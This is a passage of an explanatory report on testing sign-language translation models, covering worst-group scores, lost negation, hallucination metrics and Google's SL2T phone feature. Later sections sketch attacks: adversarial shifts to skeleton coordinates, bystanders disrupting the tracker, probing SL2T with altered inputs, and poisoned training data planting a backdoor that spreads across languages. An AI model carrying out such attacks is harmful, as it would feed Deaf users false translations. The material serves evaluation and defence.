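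The best tracker also varies with the task. For Icelandic signs, Ingimundarson and colleagues found that MediaPipe worked better than AlphaPose and SDPose, although both had beaten it in translation. On their largest task, with 849 signs, accuracy was 8.4% with MediaPipe, 4.0% with SDPose and 3.1% with AlphaPose. Their recogniser used only 54 of the tracked points, which may have removed some of the other trackers' advantages. A developer should compare trackers within the finished system and on its users' cameras.

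### Reporting the worst-served group

A good test uses signers and sentences that are both absent from the training data. It varies one condition at a time, preferably with real cameras and lamps rather than edited video. For example, a tester could film each signer with four cameras at once, at 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The signing is then identical in all four videos, and editing artifacts can't affect the result. The tester could vary the lighting by dimming the room in measured steps, although the signer would have to repeat the sentences at each step.

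The tester should also report each group of signers separately, because an overall average follows the largest group. If group g has n_g sentences and accuracy a_g, then

average = (sum of n_g × a_g) / (total number of sentences),
worst-group score = the smallest a_g.

Suppose a test contains 900 sentences from right-handed signers and 100 from left-handed ones, and the developer compares two versions of a system.

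| Signers | Sentences | Correct, version 1 | Correct, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-handed | 900 | 828 (92%) | 855 (95%) |
| Left-handed | 100 | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 878 (87.8%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Version 2 improves average accuracy, but accuracy for left-handed signers falls from 50% to 40%. The worst-group score reveals this decline, which the average obscures.

Few sign collections can support such comparisons. The Icelandic collection has only one left-handed signer among 33, who appears in 267 of the 1,845 clips, so testers can't separate the effect of handedness from that of the signer's style. Ingimundarson and colleagues report no results by signer. Testers could partly isolate handedness by mirroring clips of right-handed signers, which changes the dominant hand and keeps the style, but also reverses any sign that points to a real place. All 33 signers are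 white, so testers can't use the collection to compare results across skin tones.

ASL Citizen, the collection used for the ASL training, includes some information on the age, region and fluency of its 52 signers. According to *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (2024), almost half of them come from the northeastern United States and the fewest from the West. Region is only a rough guide to dialect, so testers would do better to ask signers which variants they use. Most of the signers are highly fluent, so results may not carry over to people who learned ASL late.

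The same study used software to estimate signers' skin tone, and the software found lighter tones more often when the frames were in black and white than when they were in colour. Comparing skin tones using labels that change with the image format could hide a real gap or create a false one. Asking signers to report their own skin tone avoids this problem.

A system can also score badly on a small group by chance. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for everyone, and a tester divides the results into 20 groups of 20 clips. The chance that at least one group scores 60% or lower is about 48%. A tester should give the number of people and clips behind each score, and confirm a weak result with new recordings before explaining it. Adding clips from new people helps more than adding clips from the same people.

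### Why passing these tests does not rule out an attack

A system could pass all these tests and still be easy to attack, because natural variation rarely produces the worst case that an attacker looks for.

In the earlier example of a three-second skeleton, with 20,700 numbers and a weight of 0.1 on each, an attacker shifted the model's score by about 2 by changing every number by 0.001. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

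0.001 × 0.1 × √20,700 ≈ 0.014.

The attacker's shift is about 144 times as large. If a wrong answer requires a shift of 0.3, random changes of this size would almost never cause one, while the attacker would succeed every time. Natural variation is larger and less random than this, but nothing makes a new signer's video differ in exactly the directions that the model handles worst. Adding another thousand signers to the test would hardly make that more likely.

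These tests can miss a backdoor even more easily, since ordinary signers are unlikely to produce the trigger. Training on edited video doesn't make a model robust to attacks either, because it prepares the model for the kinds of change in the training set. Neither Hu and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested any attacks on their models.

The tests are more informative about crude interference by bystanders. If accuracy collapses at a certain light level, a prankster with a lamp could cause the collapse without knowing anything about the model.

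## Lost negation and invented sentences: testing whether meaning survives

Even in good light and with a familiar signer, a sign-language translation system can miss a headshake or a raised eyebrow and still produce a fluent sentence. Almost all the evidence on such errors comes from sign data, but hardly any of it involves deliberate attacks.

### What a Saudi Sign Language model does with the face

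In Saudi Sign Language, only raised eyebrows and a forward tilt of the head separate a yes/no question from a statement. A furrowed brow, squinted eyes and a downturned mouth together strengthen a verb or adjective, much like "very" in English. In *Lost in Expression*, Sazonov, Gurbuz and Malaia (2026) examined whether a model uses such signals. They fine-tuned Uni-Sign, which works from pose landmarks, on Isharah-1000, a set of 15,000 clips of 18 signers performing up to 1,000 sentences. They used the model for both continuous recognition and translation.

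They tested each task on a random split of the clips, on new signers and on new sentences. To see which landmarks influenced the output, they used integrated gradients, a method that compares the real skeleton x with a blank one, x₀, in which every coordinate is zero:

contribution of a coordinate = (x − x₀) × (average gradient on the way from x₀ to x).

They then added up the contributions of the hands, body and face.

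| Test clips | Word error rate, recognition | BLEU, translation | Face's share, recognition | Face's share, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 17.8% | 81.6 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| New signers | 49.6% | 52.2 | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| New sentences | 90.7% | 2.1 | 4.4% | 2.2% |

On new sentences, none of the model's translations matched the correct sentence exactly, and nearly all were sentences from the training data. Suppose the training data contain "the shop is open" but not "the shop is not open". A model that recalls whole sentences can only translate the second as some other sentence from the training data. The high score on the random split is therefore no evidence that Uni-Sign can handle negation.

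The face contributed little in any test. Uni-Sign's 18 face landmarks leave out the eyebrows, so the model never received half of the question marker. A headshake would mainly move the points on the nose, eyes and ears, which Sazonov and colleagues counted as part of the body. On the random split, those five points contributed 12.7% in recognition and 6.5% in translation, so the face figures may understate the role of head movement.

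Sazonov and colleagues suspect that the model used the face mainly to identify the signer, because the face's share in translation was highest on new signers. This evidence is weak, since the face's share in recognition fell slightly on new signers, and the differences are only a few percentage points and come from comparing separately trained models.

The study doesn't report separate results for negation or questions, so it can't show how often Uni-Sign lost either. That would be hard to measure on Isharah-1000 anyway, because each sequence of glosses goes with a single sentence and a model can pick the right one from the hands alone. Several signers also wear a niqab, which hides all of the face but the eyes, and the tracker sometimes placed their facial landmarks in impossible positions. A fluent signer can recover much of the grammar from the way a veiled person's head moves.

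### Negation in American Sign Language

More direct results on negation come from the ASL test by Karabüklü and colleagues, which also includes pairs such as "Bob hasn't sent the letter" and "Bob has sent the letter". For a sentence of n bytes, they computed the surprisal

S = −(1/n) × sum of log p(byte | text so far, signing).

The model passes if it assigns the higher surprisal to the wrong sentence. A model that guessed would pass half the time. The researchers repeated the test with the signer's face or hands greyed out.

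| What the clip contains | Clips | Nothing hidden | Face hidden | Hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 119 | 87% | 77% | 61% |
| A fingerspelled word | 170 | 78% | 72% | 49% |
| A negated sentence | 104 | 80% | 77% | 69% |
| A sentence without negation | 104 | 65% | 66% | 34% |
| A statement, not a question | 150 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The 80% for negated sentences is less impressive when compared with the row below. With the hands hidden, the model preferred the negative sentence about two times in three, whether or not the signer had negated anything. Averaging the two rows removes most of this bias and gives 72.5% with nothing hidden and 51.5% with the hands hidden, which is barely better than guessing. The model still had the signer's face and body position when the hands were hidden, so it apparently got almost nothing from the headshake. A version that the researchers retrained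 without the face did just as well on negated sentences, at 81%.

Similarly, the 97% score on statements is not evidence of understanding, since the model scored 96% with no view of the hands. It tends to choose statements regardless of what the person signs, which is also why it failed on yes/no questions.

### How a translator invents a sentence

Training rewards a translation model for predicting the next word of the reference translation, whether it relied on the signing or on the preceding words. Weather forecasts follow set patterns, so a model can learn that "the wind blows weakly to moderately from the" is usually followed by a compass direction. If the signer's hand is blurred, the model can still write "north", a hallucination as fluent as a correct translation.

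Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, saw signs of this in a general video model they had trained to translate ASL. The model wrote fluent sentences while directing much of its attention to the background and the signer's clothes, but attention is only a rough guide to what information a model uses.

Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, measured the influence of the signing more directly. They ran a model with the right video, with no video and with a video of something else, then compared the probabilities of each word it had chosen:

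margin = log p(word | right video) − log [the larger of p(word | no video) and p(word | wrong video)].

Suppose the model gives "north" a probability of 0.60 with the right video. If the probability without any video is 0.55, the margin is only 0.09, and the word is mostly a guess. If the probability without video is 0.05, the margin is 2.48, and the word came mostly from the signing. A large margin doesn't prove the word is correct, because the model may have misread a sign it relied on.

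They combined this margin with other measures of how the model's internal state changes when the video is removed, giving each sentence a risk score. A communication app could use this score to decide when to withhold a translation. The next table gives the probability that a translation with unsupported words received a higher risk score than one without, so 0.50 is no better than chance. Gloss-based models learn from glosses during training, while gloss-free models learn only from video and text.

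| Model and data | Score from removing or swapping the video | The model's own confidence | Both, with other text measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss-free, German | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gloss-free, Chinese | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gloss-based, German | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Gloss-based, Chinese | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The extra runs added little to the confidence score that the gloss-free model already produces, but they helped much more with the gloss-based model. The paper also reports up to 97% accuracy at detecting hallucination, but it counts any translation with even one unsupported word as hallucinated. Its other figures suggest that well over 90% of the Chinese translations met that definition, so flagging every translation would probably have been about as accurate.

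### How often it happens

Hamidullah and colleagues compared each translation with the reference text, not with the signing, and measured the share of its content words that did not appear in the reference. This was about 50% on German weather forecasts and 53% on everyday Chinese signing, rising to 66% when they added heavy noise to the Chinese video features. These figures overestimate hallucination because correct synonyms also count as unsupported.

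Yazdani and colleagues had a language model sort the translations of 642 German test sentences by severity, again by comparing them with the reference.

| Translation model | None | Small | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT (gloss-based) | 46% | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| SpaMo | 32% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| SEM-SLT | 29% | 35% | 27% | 9% |
| Signformer | 14% | 30% | 29% | 28% |

Even the best model changed or invented something in more than half its sentences. No signer checked the ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 28% is too large for a few misjudged paraphrases to explain.

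The smaller errors may be more dangerous. In one example from Hamidullah and colleagues, the signer forecast wind from the southeast and the gloss-free model wrote "north to northeast". In another, the correct temperatures were 13 degrees in steady rain and 21 on the Upper Rhine, but the model wrote 13 on the Baltic coast and 11 in Upper Franconia, neither of which was in the forecast. A reader could not spot either error.

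These comparisons do not establish that glosses prevent hallucination, because the models differ in many other ways. Hamidullah and colleagues also offer a formal proof that training without glosses increases hallucination, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the proof's assumptions that such training weakens the model's use of the video and that weak use causes hallucination.

They also made both models begin their translations with a phrase that didn't fit, such as "during the day" for a forecast about the night. In the nine published examples for each model, the phrase misled the gloss-free model eight times and the gloss-based model twice. But most of these examples use different clips for the two models, and on the three clips where both had to begin with the same phrase, it misled each model twice.

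### Why word overlap misses a lost "not"

Suppose the reference translation is "please do not open the door before the alarm has stopped". One system writes "please do open the door before the alarm has stopped". Another writes "please keep the door closed until the alarm has stopped". BLEU scores them as

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Here both outputs have 10 words and the reference has 11, so B = exp(1 − 11/10) = 0.905 for both.

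| | "do open the door" | "keep the door closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| BLEU | 75.2 | 29.4 |

The translation that reverses the instruction scores more than twice as high as the correct paraphrase. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which hides the error further. If a system dropped "not" from 50 of 1,000 sentences like this one and translated everything else perfectly, its BLEU score would be 98.8.

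Adding more reference translations solves only part of the problem. In *Beyond a Single Reference*, Javorek, Železný and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five paraphrases of each reference in the ASL dataset How2Sign, and gave each translation its best score against any of them. Their translation model's BLEU score rose from 7.46 to 8.86. Six people rated 70 of the translations, and the rank correlation between BLEU and their ratings rose from 0.657 to 0.685. The correlation rose more, from 0.578 to 0.659, on the 48 translations with very low or very high BLEU scores. Training on the paraphrases made translations worse, lowering BLEU to between 6.2 and 6.5.

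In the door example, adding a second reference that matched the correct paraphrase would raise the paraphrase's score from 29.4 to 100. But the output that lost "not" would still score 75.2, because the method takes the best match. Extra references can raise the scores of correct translations that a single reference scores too low, but they don't lower the scores of dangerous ones.

Scores meant to measure meaning can also be lenient. In an example from Yazdani and colleagues, the reference is a warning of night frost in the south, but the translation describes the frost as severe in places. A language model used as a judge gave the translation 75 out of 100. After the researchers had it reworded to read more smoothly, it scored 85, although it still overstated the frost.

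### Scoring by questions

A more direct test is whether a reader could answer questions about the signing from the translation alone. *Beyond BLEU* generates multiple-choice questions from each reference about details such as who acted, quantity, time and negation. A language model then answers them from the translation, with "not stated" among the options. Automatic checks discard questions the language model can answer without any text.

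This method distinguishes systems with nearly equal BLEU scores. On the German forecasts, two models scored 23.6 and 23.5 in BLEU, but their translations supported correct answers to 56.2% and 65.5% of the questions. *Beyond BLEU* also reports that about 37% of the BLEU score comes from function words such as prepositions, which often have no separate sign. With both the hands and the face masked, five gloss-free models still scored about 7.3 BLEU points on the forecasts, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst of the six systems tested.

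Guessing can inflate question scores too. With the hands masked, the models kept 64 to 80% of their question scores on the German forecasts, but only 4 to 16% on everyday Chinese signing. Forecasts are so predictable that a model can get many facts right without seeing the hands.

*Beyond BLEU* tested reversed meanings on pairs of written rather than signed sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The question score ranked a true paraphrase above a reversed sentence 83% of the time, compared with 61% for BLEU. But reversed English sentences still scored 55.7% on average, because most of the questions concerned details that had not changed. The German forecasts have about nine questions per sentence, so a translation that loses a "not" still scores about 89% if only one answer changes. An evaluator should therefore report results for the negation questions separately.

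*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) does report results by category. The benchmark has 2,350 multiple-choice questions about the same German and Chinese collections. One language model wrote each question with a correct answer and four wrong ones. The researchers kept a question only if two language models failed to answer it without the reference sentence and the first model could answer it with it. Twenty people then checked more than a fifth of the questions and gave them average ratings of 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

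| Category | MMSTL, German | SpaMo, German | MMSTL, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 67.7% | 59.4% | 62.9% |
| Number | 77.6% | 66.8% | 25.3% |
| Time | 84.2% | 79.4% | 60.3% |
| Weather | 75.3% | 70.8% | – |
| Action | – | – | 61.3% |
| Object | – | – | 52.1% |
| Person | – | – | 64.0% |
| All questions | 75.2% | 68.5% | 56.7% |

MMSTL and SpaMo are only 1.4 BLEU points apart on the German data, but nearly 11 percentage points apart on numbers. The 25.3% for Chinese numbers is very poor, though better than a comparison with the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options suggests. General video models that can't translate signing scored only 5 to 7% overall, because the selection process had removed questions a language model could guess.

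SLU-2K has no category for negation or the difference between a question and a statement. It also derives every question from the written reference, so it can't detect anything in the signing that the reference omits.

### A test for preserved meaning

A better test would start from pairs of signed sentences that differ in one feature. Fluent signers would write and record them, with the same person, clothes and camera in both clips of each pair.

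| Feature | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Bob sent the letter. | Bob didn't send the letter. |
| Number | The film starts at seven. | The film starts at eight. |
| Name | Ann is coming. | Ana is coming. |
| Time | She left yesterday. | She's leaving tomorrow. |
| Who did what to whom | Mom gives Dad the key. | Dad gives Mom the key. |

The negation pairs should include some where the signer uses the sign NOT and others where only a headshake marks the negation, to the extent that fluent signers find both natural. Without the headshake-only pairs, a system could pass by reading only the hands. The names should be short and similar, because a single wrong letter can identify someone else.

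A reader who hasn't seen the clips decides whether each translation fits the first sentence, the second or neither. The system passes a pair only if it gets both clips right. A system that always writes a negative sentence would therefore pass no pairs, even though it would be right on half the negation clips. The test also works on a commercial product that returns only its output, whereas the surprisal test needs the model's probabilities.

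Each feature needs a fair number of pairs, because a system that fails 3% of negation pairs still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row. Recording several signers would keep the result from depending on one person's headshake.

The test should also include clips with no signing, such as someone sitting still, scratching their nose, drinking or waving away a fly. The correct output is no text, so any sentence the system writes is a hallucination, and scorers don't have to judge whether different wordings mean the same thing. Research models may do badly on these clips. When *Beyond BLEU* replaced the visual input with noise, the models still produced 69 to 78% as many of the reference's function words as they had with real signing.

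Fluent signers should then watch each clip, read the translation and rate how serious any error is. The scale that Yazdani and colleagues used measures how much of a sentence is invented, which is a different thing. A wholly invented weather report in the middle of a chat about dinner would probably make the reader ask again, while a lost "not" would not. Raters could use a scale like this one:

- 0: the meaning is intact.
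- 1: the meaning has changed, but the error is trivial or the reader would notice it.
- 10: the reader would probably believe the error and act on it.

Suppose two systems each translate 200 sentences. System A makes 40 errors of severity 1 and two of severity 10, and system B makes ten of severity 1 and eight of severity 10. A's average severity per sentence is (40 + 20)/200 = 0.30, and B's is (10 + 80)/200 = 0.45. B scores worse even though it makes fewer than half as many errors. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, and the same mistake does more harm in a clinic than in a café, so an evaluator should publish the number of errors at each severity level as well as the average.

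### Measuring an attack by changed meaning

Researchers can use the same clips to measure an attack. Many attack studies would report how far BLEU fell, but a researcher who looked for the largest drop could end up preferring a harmless attack. In the door example, if a system had translated the sentence perfectly, an attack that removed "not" would lower its score by 25 points, while one that produced the correct paraphrase would lower it by 71.

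A more useful measure is

meaning-change rate = (clips whose translated meaning the attack made wrong) / (clips translated correctly beforehand).

As with attacks on single signs, an attack on a clip counts as successful only if fluent signers still read the original meaning in the altered input. Suppose a system translates 150 of 200 clips correctly. After the attack, the wording changes in 60 of those 150. Raters judge 35 of the new translations to be paraphrases and 25 to be wrong. Signers then look at the altered skeletons for those 25 and find that five now show a different sentence. The attack has therefore succeeded on 20 of the 150 clips, or 13%.

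The evaluator should repeat the test with random noise of the same size. If noise alone changes the meaning of 12 clips, most of the damage comes from the system's own instability rather than the attacker's skill.

Minimal pairs also give a targeted attack a precise goal, to make the system output the other sentence of the pair. An attacker with full access to the model could search for a small change to the input that makes the model assign a higher probability to the wrong sentence than to the right one. The evaluator still has to check the system's output, because the system may write a third sentence whichever of the two is more probable.

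Some attacks will make the system abstain or produce gibberish. These failures need a separate count because they interrupt a conversation without attributing false statements to the signer. For clips with no signing, the evaluator can count how often the attack makes the system write a sentence.

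## Google's SL2T: a phone feature limited to low-stakes use

Google announced SL2T on 12 August 2026 as the model behind two features of its Pixel 11 phones. In Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, Deaf users can sign wherever they would otherwise type. In Live Transcribe, an app that captions speech, they can read what a hearing person says and sign a reply. The published results come from sign data, but Google DeepMind doesn't describe any attack tests or any evaluation by people outside the project. For now, safety depends largely on where people use the features and whether they catch mistakes.

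### From the front camera to English

Suppose a signer holds the phone in one hand and signs "I can't come at seven" with the other. They first tap a sign-language icon in Gboard's toolbar, and the front camera starts filming (Gangwar, 2026, *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text*). MediaPipe Holistic, a tracking program on the phone, then finds points on the signer's body, hands and face in every frame.

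MediaPipe Holistic can supply up to 543 points, 468 of them on the face. At three coordinates per point and 30 frames a second, the full set would produce about 49,000 numbers a second. Google DeepMind doesn't state how many points SL2T receives. The choice of points matters because a model without eyebrow points, like the one tested on Saudi Sign Language, misses the eyebrow movements that help mark a question.

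The phone sends the coordinates to a Google server, where SL2T converts them directly into English without first producing glosses. This removes a limit on vocabulary and lets SL2T use information from the face, though it may not do so.

The English text appears while the person is still signing, which makes negation harder to translate. English puts "can't" before "come", but an ASL signer can put a negative sign after the verb. A system that writes "I can come" too early has to correct it, but waiting for the negative sign slows the conversation. Google DeepMind worked on reducing the delay, but doesn't report how long it is or how often the text changes after it first appears.

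SL2T was trained on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages. About a quarter was ASL, roughly 25 times as much as in YouTube-ASL. The full training set was about 30 times the size of the multilingual YouTube collection that Tanzer and Zhang built. *Scaling Sign Language Translation* (Zhang, Tanzer and Firat, 2024) increased the amount of training data, the size of the model and the number of translation directions. Tanzer, who worked on both projects, later joined the core SL2T team.

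In Google's experiments, a model trained on many sign languages did better than models trained on one. This is plausible, since sign languages share some ways of using space and the face. But the languages other than ASL average at most about 1,500 hours of data each, and some surely have much less. Good results in ASL are therefore weak evidence of how well the feature will work in the languages Google plans to add.

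### A score of 70 and three mistakes

Google DeepMind tested SL2T on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark of English sentences that people have translated into ASL. The model translates the signing back into English. Without training on examples from the benchmark, it scored 70 on BLEURT, well above any earlier published result.

The BLEURT score is evidence of a large improvement in translation, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences were right. BLEURT is poor at detecting single changes in meaning, so the score doesn't show how often SL2T turns a question into a statement.

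The benchmark also differs from everyday signing. Google's five published examples concern the Cook Islands, a rugby tournament, income tax, a feathered animal and descendants on another planet. People translating written English may follow its structure more closely than they would when chatting with a friend. But these sentences are longer and denser than most text messages, so SL2T might do better on a message like "running late, start without me" than on the benchmark.

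Two of the five translations contain clear errors.

| Original English | SL2T's translation | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| a bird of prey | a creature that "eats grey" | Yes, because it makes no sense |
| claws like a Velociraptor's | no mention of claws | No |
| games that "kicked off" at 10 | games that "start" at 10 | Only if they knew the games were over |

Google chose the examples, so two out of five is not an estimate of the error rate. Google attributes "grey" to rapid fingerspelling. The missing claws involve a classifier, a handshape that represents a type of object and can show its shape or movement. The third error arose because the sentence came without context showing when the games took place. ASL signers often establish the time once, with a sign such as YESTERDAY, and don't mark it again on each verb.

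In a real conversation, the signer may have established the time frame several messages earlier. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of the earlier conversation SL2T uses. If SL2T ignores that context, it could translate "the meeting started at ten" as "the meeting starts at ten", and a colleague might turn up after it has ended.

"Eats grey" at least looks wrong, but a misspelled name usually won't. Suppose a model reads each fingerspelled letter correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of getting a word of n letters entirely right is

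0.95ⁿ,

or 74% for a six-letter surname and 60% for a ten-letter street name. Context would improve these odds for ordinary words, but much less for names.

### One hand, the left hand and no signing

A signer who holds the phone has only one hand free. Signers are used to this because they also sign while carrying things. A sign in which both hands do the same thing is often still clear with one hand, but a sign in which one hand acts on the other loses part of its form. Google DeepMind says it improved SL2T's performance on one-handed signing but gives no score.

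Support for one-handed signing may make tracking failures harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues found that MediaPipe often loses track of a hand. In the translation model's input, a lost hand may look much like one that is out of view holding the phone. A system that accepts one-handed signing therefore can't treat a missing hand as a fault and ask the signer to repeat as easily as one that always expects two hands. It may instead write a fluent sentence from half of each sign.

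The app could ask whether the signer is using one hand or two, or use the phone's motion sensors to detect whether someone is holding it. A tester could measure the problem by recording two-handed signing, deleting one hand's points from some of the frames, and counting how often the translation's meaning changes.

Google DeepMind also worked on fairness for left-handed signers, who make up about 10% of signers. It doesn't report their results separately, so their score could be much lower than the overall score.

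The third practical problem is that the system can produce text when nobody is signing, such as when the user scratches their nose, adjusts the phone or waits for an answer. If this happened in 1% of pauses, a conversation with 50 pauses would have a 39% chance of at least one such error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Google DeepMind says it worked on preventing these errors but publishes no rate. Even if it prevented them, the model could still make up details while someone is signing, which are harder for a reader to notice.

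### What counts as low stakes

Google set up the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, a group of Deaf organisations and subject experts, to guide the release. Together they wrote an impact report on SL2T 1.0 in Gboard and Live Transcribe. According to Now Toronto's *‘This is what AI should be used for’*, the report restricts the current version to low-stakes uses such as messaging, web searches, note-taking and casual conversation. Google says the feature should not replace qualified interpreters when the stakes are high. *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) also reports the restriction.

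Restricting SL2T to low-stakes use is meant to keep errors, including those nobody notices, where they do little harm, but it doesn't prevent them. This makes sense for a system with known weaknesses. According to Now Toronto, Google acknowledges weaknesses with regional signs, grammatical details, facial expressions, rare signs and rapid fingerspelling.

But these are common in casual conversation. Friends ask each other questions and fingerspell the names of people and restaurants. Mistakes in casual conversation can also be dangerous. Someone invited to dinner may sign "I'm allergic to nuts" to the person cooking, and a lost or altered word could put the guest in hospital.

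The keyboard also works in almost any app, including apps for banking and for messaging a clinic. Google DeepMind suggests using it to give tasks to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. A mistranslation usually wastes a few seconds in a web search, but it might make Gemini delete photos that the user wanted to keep. Gemini should therefore ask for confirmation before it does anything that is hard to undo.

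People who haven't read the impact report may expect too much of the feature. Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter*, tells readers that their phone is ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter". A receptionist or police officer who believes this might offer a phone when the signer has asked for a human interpreter. Even a signer who knows the feature's limits may be unable to get the other person to accept them.

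Google could add a warning that appears when the translation mentions medicines, contracts or emergencies. But the app would have to look for these words in SL2T's output, so the warning might not appear if SL2T had mistranslated them. Blocking such messages would be worse, because hearing people can dictate a message to their doctor and accept the risk of an error, and Deaf people should have the same choice. Asking the signer to confirm names, numbers and negations would interfere less, but the app would still miss a "not" that SL2T had dropped.

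### Preview and editing

Before sending a message, users can switch from signing to typing to review or correct the text. This is Gboard's strongest safeguard because signers know what they meant and can spot a wrong name or a missing "not" that the recipient would have no reason to question.

Signers can check the result only if they read English well. Google DeepMind points out that deaf people vary greatly in how well they sign, speak, read and write. Its testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English. Some people just type more slowly than they sign, but others have English as a second language and find it hard to write. The second group may benefit most from signing to a phone, but may also have the most trouble checking the result.

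Suppose two people each sign 1,000 messages and SL2T gets 100 wrong for each. One reads English easily and catches 90 of the errors, so 1% of their messages go out wrong. The other reads English less easily and catches only 40, so 6% go out wrong. Measuring errors only before review would miss this difference, so an evaluation should also measure them after review and report the results separately for people with different levels of English.

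Even good readers miss mistakes, especially in short messages that look right at a glance. "I can come at seven" differs from "I can't come at seven" by an apostrophe and a letter. Reviewing every message carefully also takes time, which reduces the advantage over typing.

Correcting an error can be difficult too. The signer can type the right word, but the feature was meant to spare them the typing. Signing the sentence again may help if the tracker briefly lost track of a hand, but if the model can't recognize a regional sign, repeating it will probably produce the same mistake. The app could suggest fingerspelling the word or using another sign, though rapid fingerspelling is another known weakness.

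The feature could instead translate the English back into ASL and show it to the signer before they send the message, so they could check it without reading English. Google is already working on generating sign language. The second translation could introduce its own errors, though, or hide errors in the first. Suppose the system has wrongly learned that the sign for one medicine means another. It would write the wrong name, then turn that name back into the sign the person originally made, so the playback would look correct.

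### Who sees the text first

Previewing the translation protects a text message because nothing goes out until the user sends it. In a face-to-face conversation, the protection depends on whether the phone has one screen or two. With a single-screen phone, the signer can read the text before turning the phone towards the other person. The folding Pixel 11 Pro Fold has a second, outer screen, and Gangwar says the translation also appears there so that the other person can read it and respond. Yuan (2026) also tells users that the translation will appear on the outer screen in Google's short guide, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*.

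If the other person sees SL2T's words as soon as it produces them, they see each error at the same time as the signer or earlier, and may react before the signer corrects it. If a negation comes late, for example, they might read "I can come" and start arranging the visit before the text changes.

The simplest solution is to keep the outer screen blank until the signer approves the sentence. This would add a tap to every turn, which is a nuisance when holding the phone in one hand and signing with the other. Showing whole sentences after a short delay would be quicker and would hide most mid-sentence changes, but signers who read English slowly would have less chance to stop a mistake. Signers should be able to choose between the two.

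### What deleting the video protects

Discarding the video protects the signer's privacy by keeping their face, home and companions out of Google's translation system, but it does not catch translation errors.

The coordinates are still personal. If SL2T can work out what someone said from them, anyone else who obtained them could do the same with a similar model. The way a person moves might also identify them, so it matters how long Google keeps the coordinates. Android Authority's *Gboard could soon be able to understand sign language* (2026) examined an unfinished version of the app in July and found a notice that the video would stay on the phone. PhoneArena's *Google is reportedly working on two useful and desired Gboard features* described the same version and added that Google would delete the gesture data when it no longer needed them. That gives no time limit, and the notice may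 have changed before the release.

Deleting the video also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If a signer says they signed "fifteen" but the phone wrote "fifty", nobody can check what they signed without the video. Saved coordinates would help, but if the hand is missing from them, an investigator can't tell whether it left the picture or the tracker lost it. The app could let users save a clip when they report an error and clearly choose who can see it. This would preserve privacy by default and give developers examples of real failures.

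### What the design leaves open to attack

SL2T receives only landmarks, so a poster behind the signer or a faint distortion in the video can affect it only by disturbing the tracker, MediaPipe Holistic. The tracker follows one person at a time, so someone who leans into the picture might draw some or all of the landmarks away from the signer. A prankster could try this without technical skill, and a passenger on a crowded bus might do it by accident. Testers should place a second person beside and behind the signer, first standing still, then waving, then signing something else.

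A bright lamp could also disrupt the tracker. The unfinished app that Android Authority examined contained a warning to move to a brighter spot. If the released version includes this warning, it would help in dim rooms, but a lamp pointed at the camera or a flickering light might need a different check.

A more skilled attacker could alter the coordinates before they reach the server, though this makes sense only if the attacker can't simply change the English text.

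Attackers can also study SL2T on their own phones, where they could use modified software to submit slightly altered coordinates repeatedly and see how the English changes. Google could slow this down by accepting requests only from the genuine app and limiting long runs of nearly identical inputs. These limits would also stop outside researchers, so Google would need to give them another way to test the model.

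It is less clear what the attacker would do with the results. They could look for a gesture that makes SL2T write something offensive, then persuade a signer to perform it as a joke. The possible disinformation attack described earlier, a doctored video of a Deaf public figure, doesn't apply to the current product because SL2T translates a user in front of the phone and doesn't caption videos on a platform. That would change if Google used the model for captions.

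Poisoned training data could affect every user at once. Watching 100,000 hours of signing would take one person more than 62 years at 1,600 hours a year, so Google can't have people check all of it closely. Google DeepMind mentions collecting data with Deaf partners but doesn't list its sources. If public videos make up a large share, an attacker could have contributed some of them.

Training on many languages together may also let a backdoor spread from one language to another. SL2T learns structures that different sign languages share, which is why data in one language can improve translation from another. An attacker could place poisoned clips in the data for a small language with few reviewers and later use the trigger in ASL. Google could test for this by planting a harmless trigger in one language of an experimental model and checking whether it works in the others.

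### More phones and little outside evidence

For more than three months, the feature worked only on the Pixel 11 series. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it was coming to selected Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones. Schenck reports that these phones need Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, Google's set of AI features for phones. Gemini Intelligence is available on the Pixel 10 series, Samsung's 2026 foldables and Galaxy S26 series, and Motorola's Signature 27. The feature still translates only ASL into English.

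Front cameras vary from phone to phone in field of view, sharpness and performance in poor light. These differences can change the landmarks SL2T receives, even though it doesn't process the image itself. Google could compare phones by mounting several side by side and recording the same person on all of them at once.

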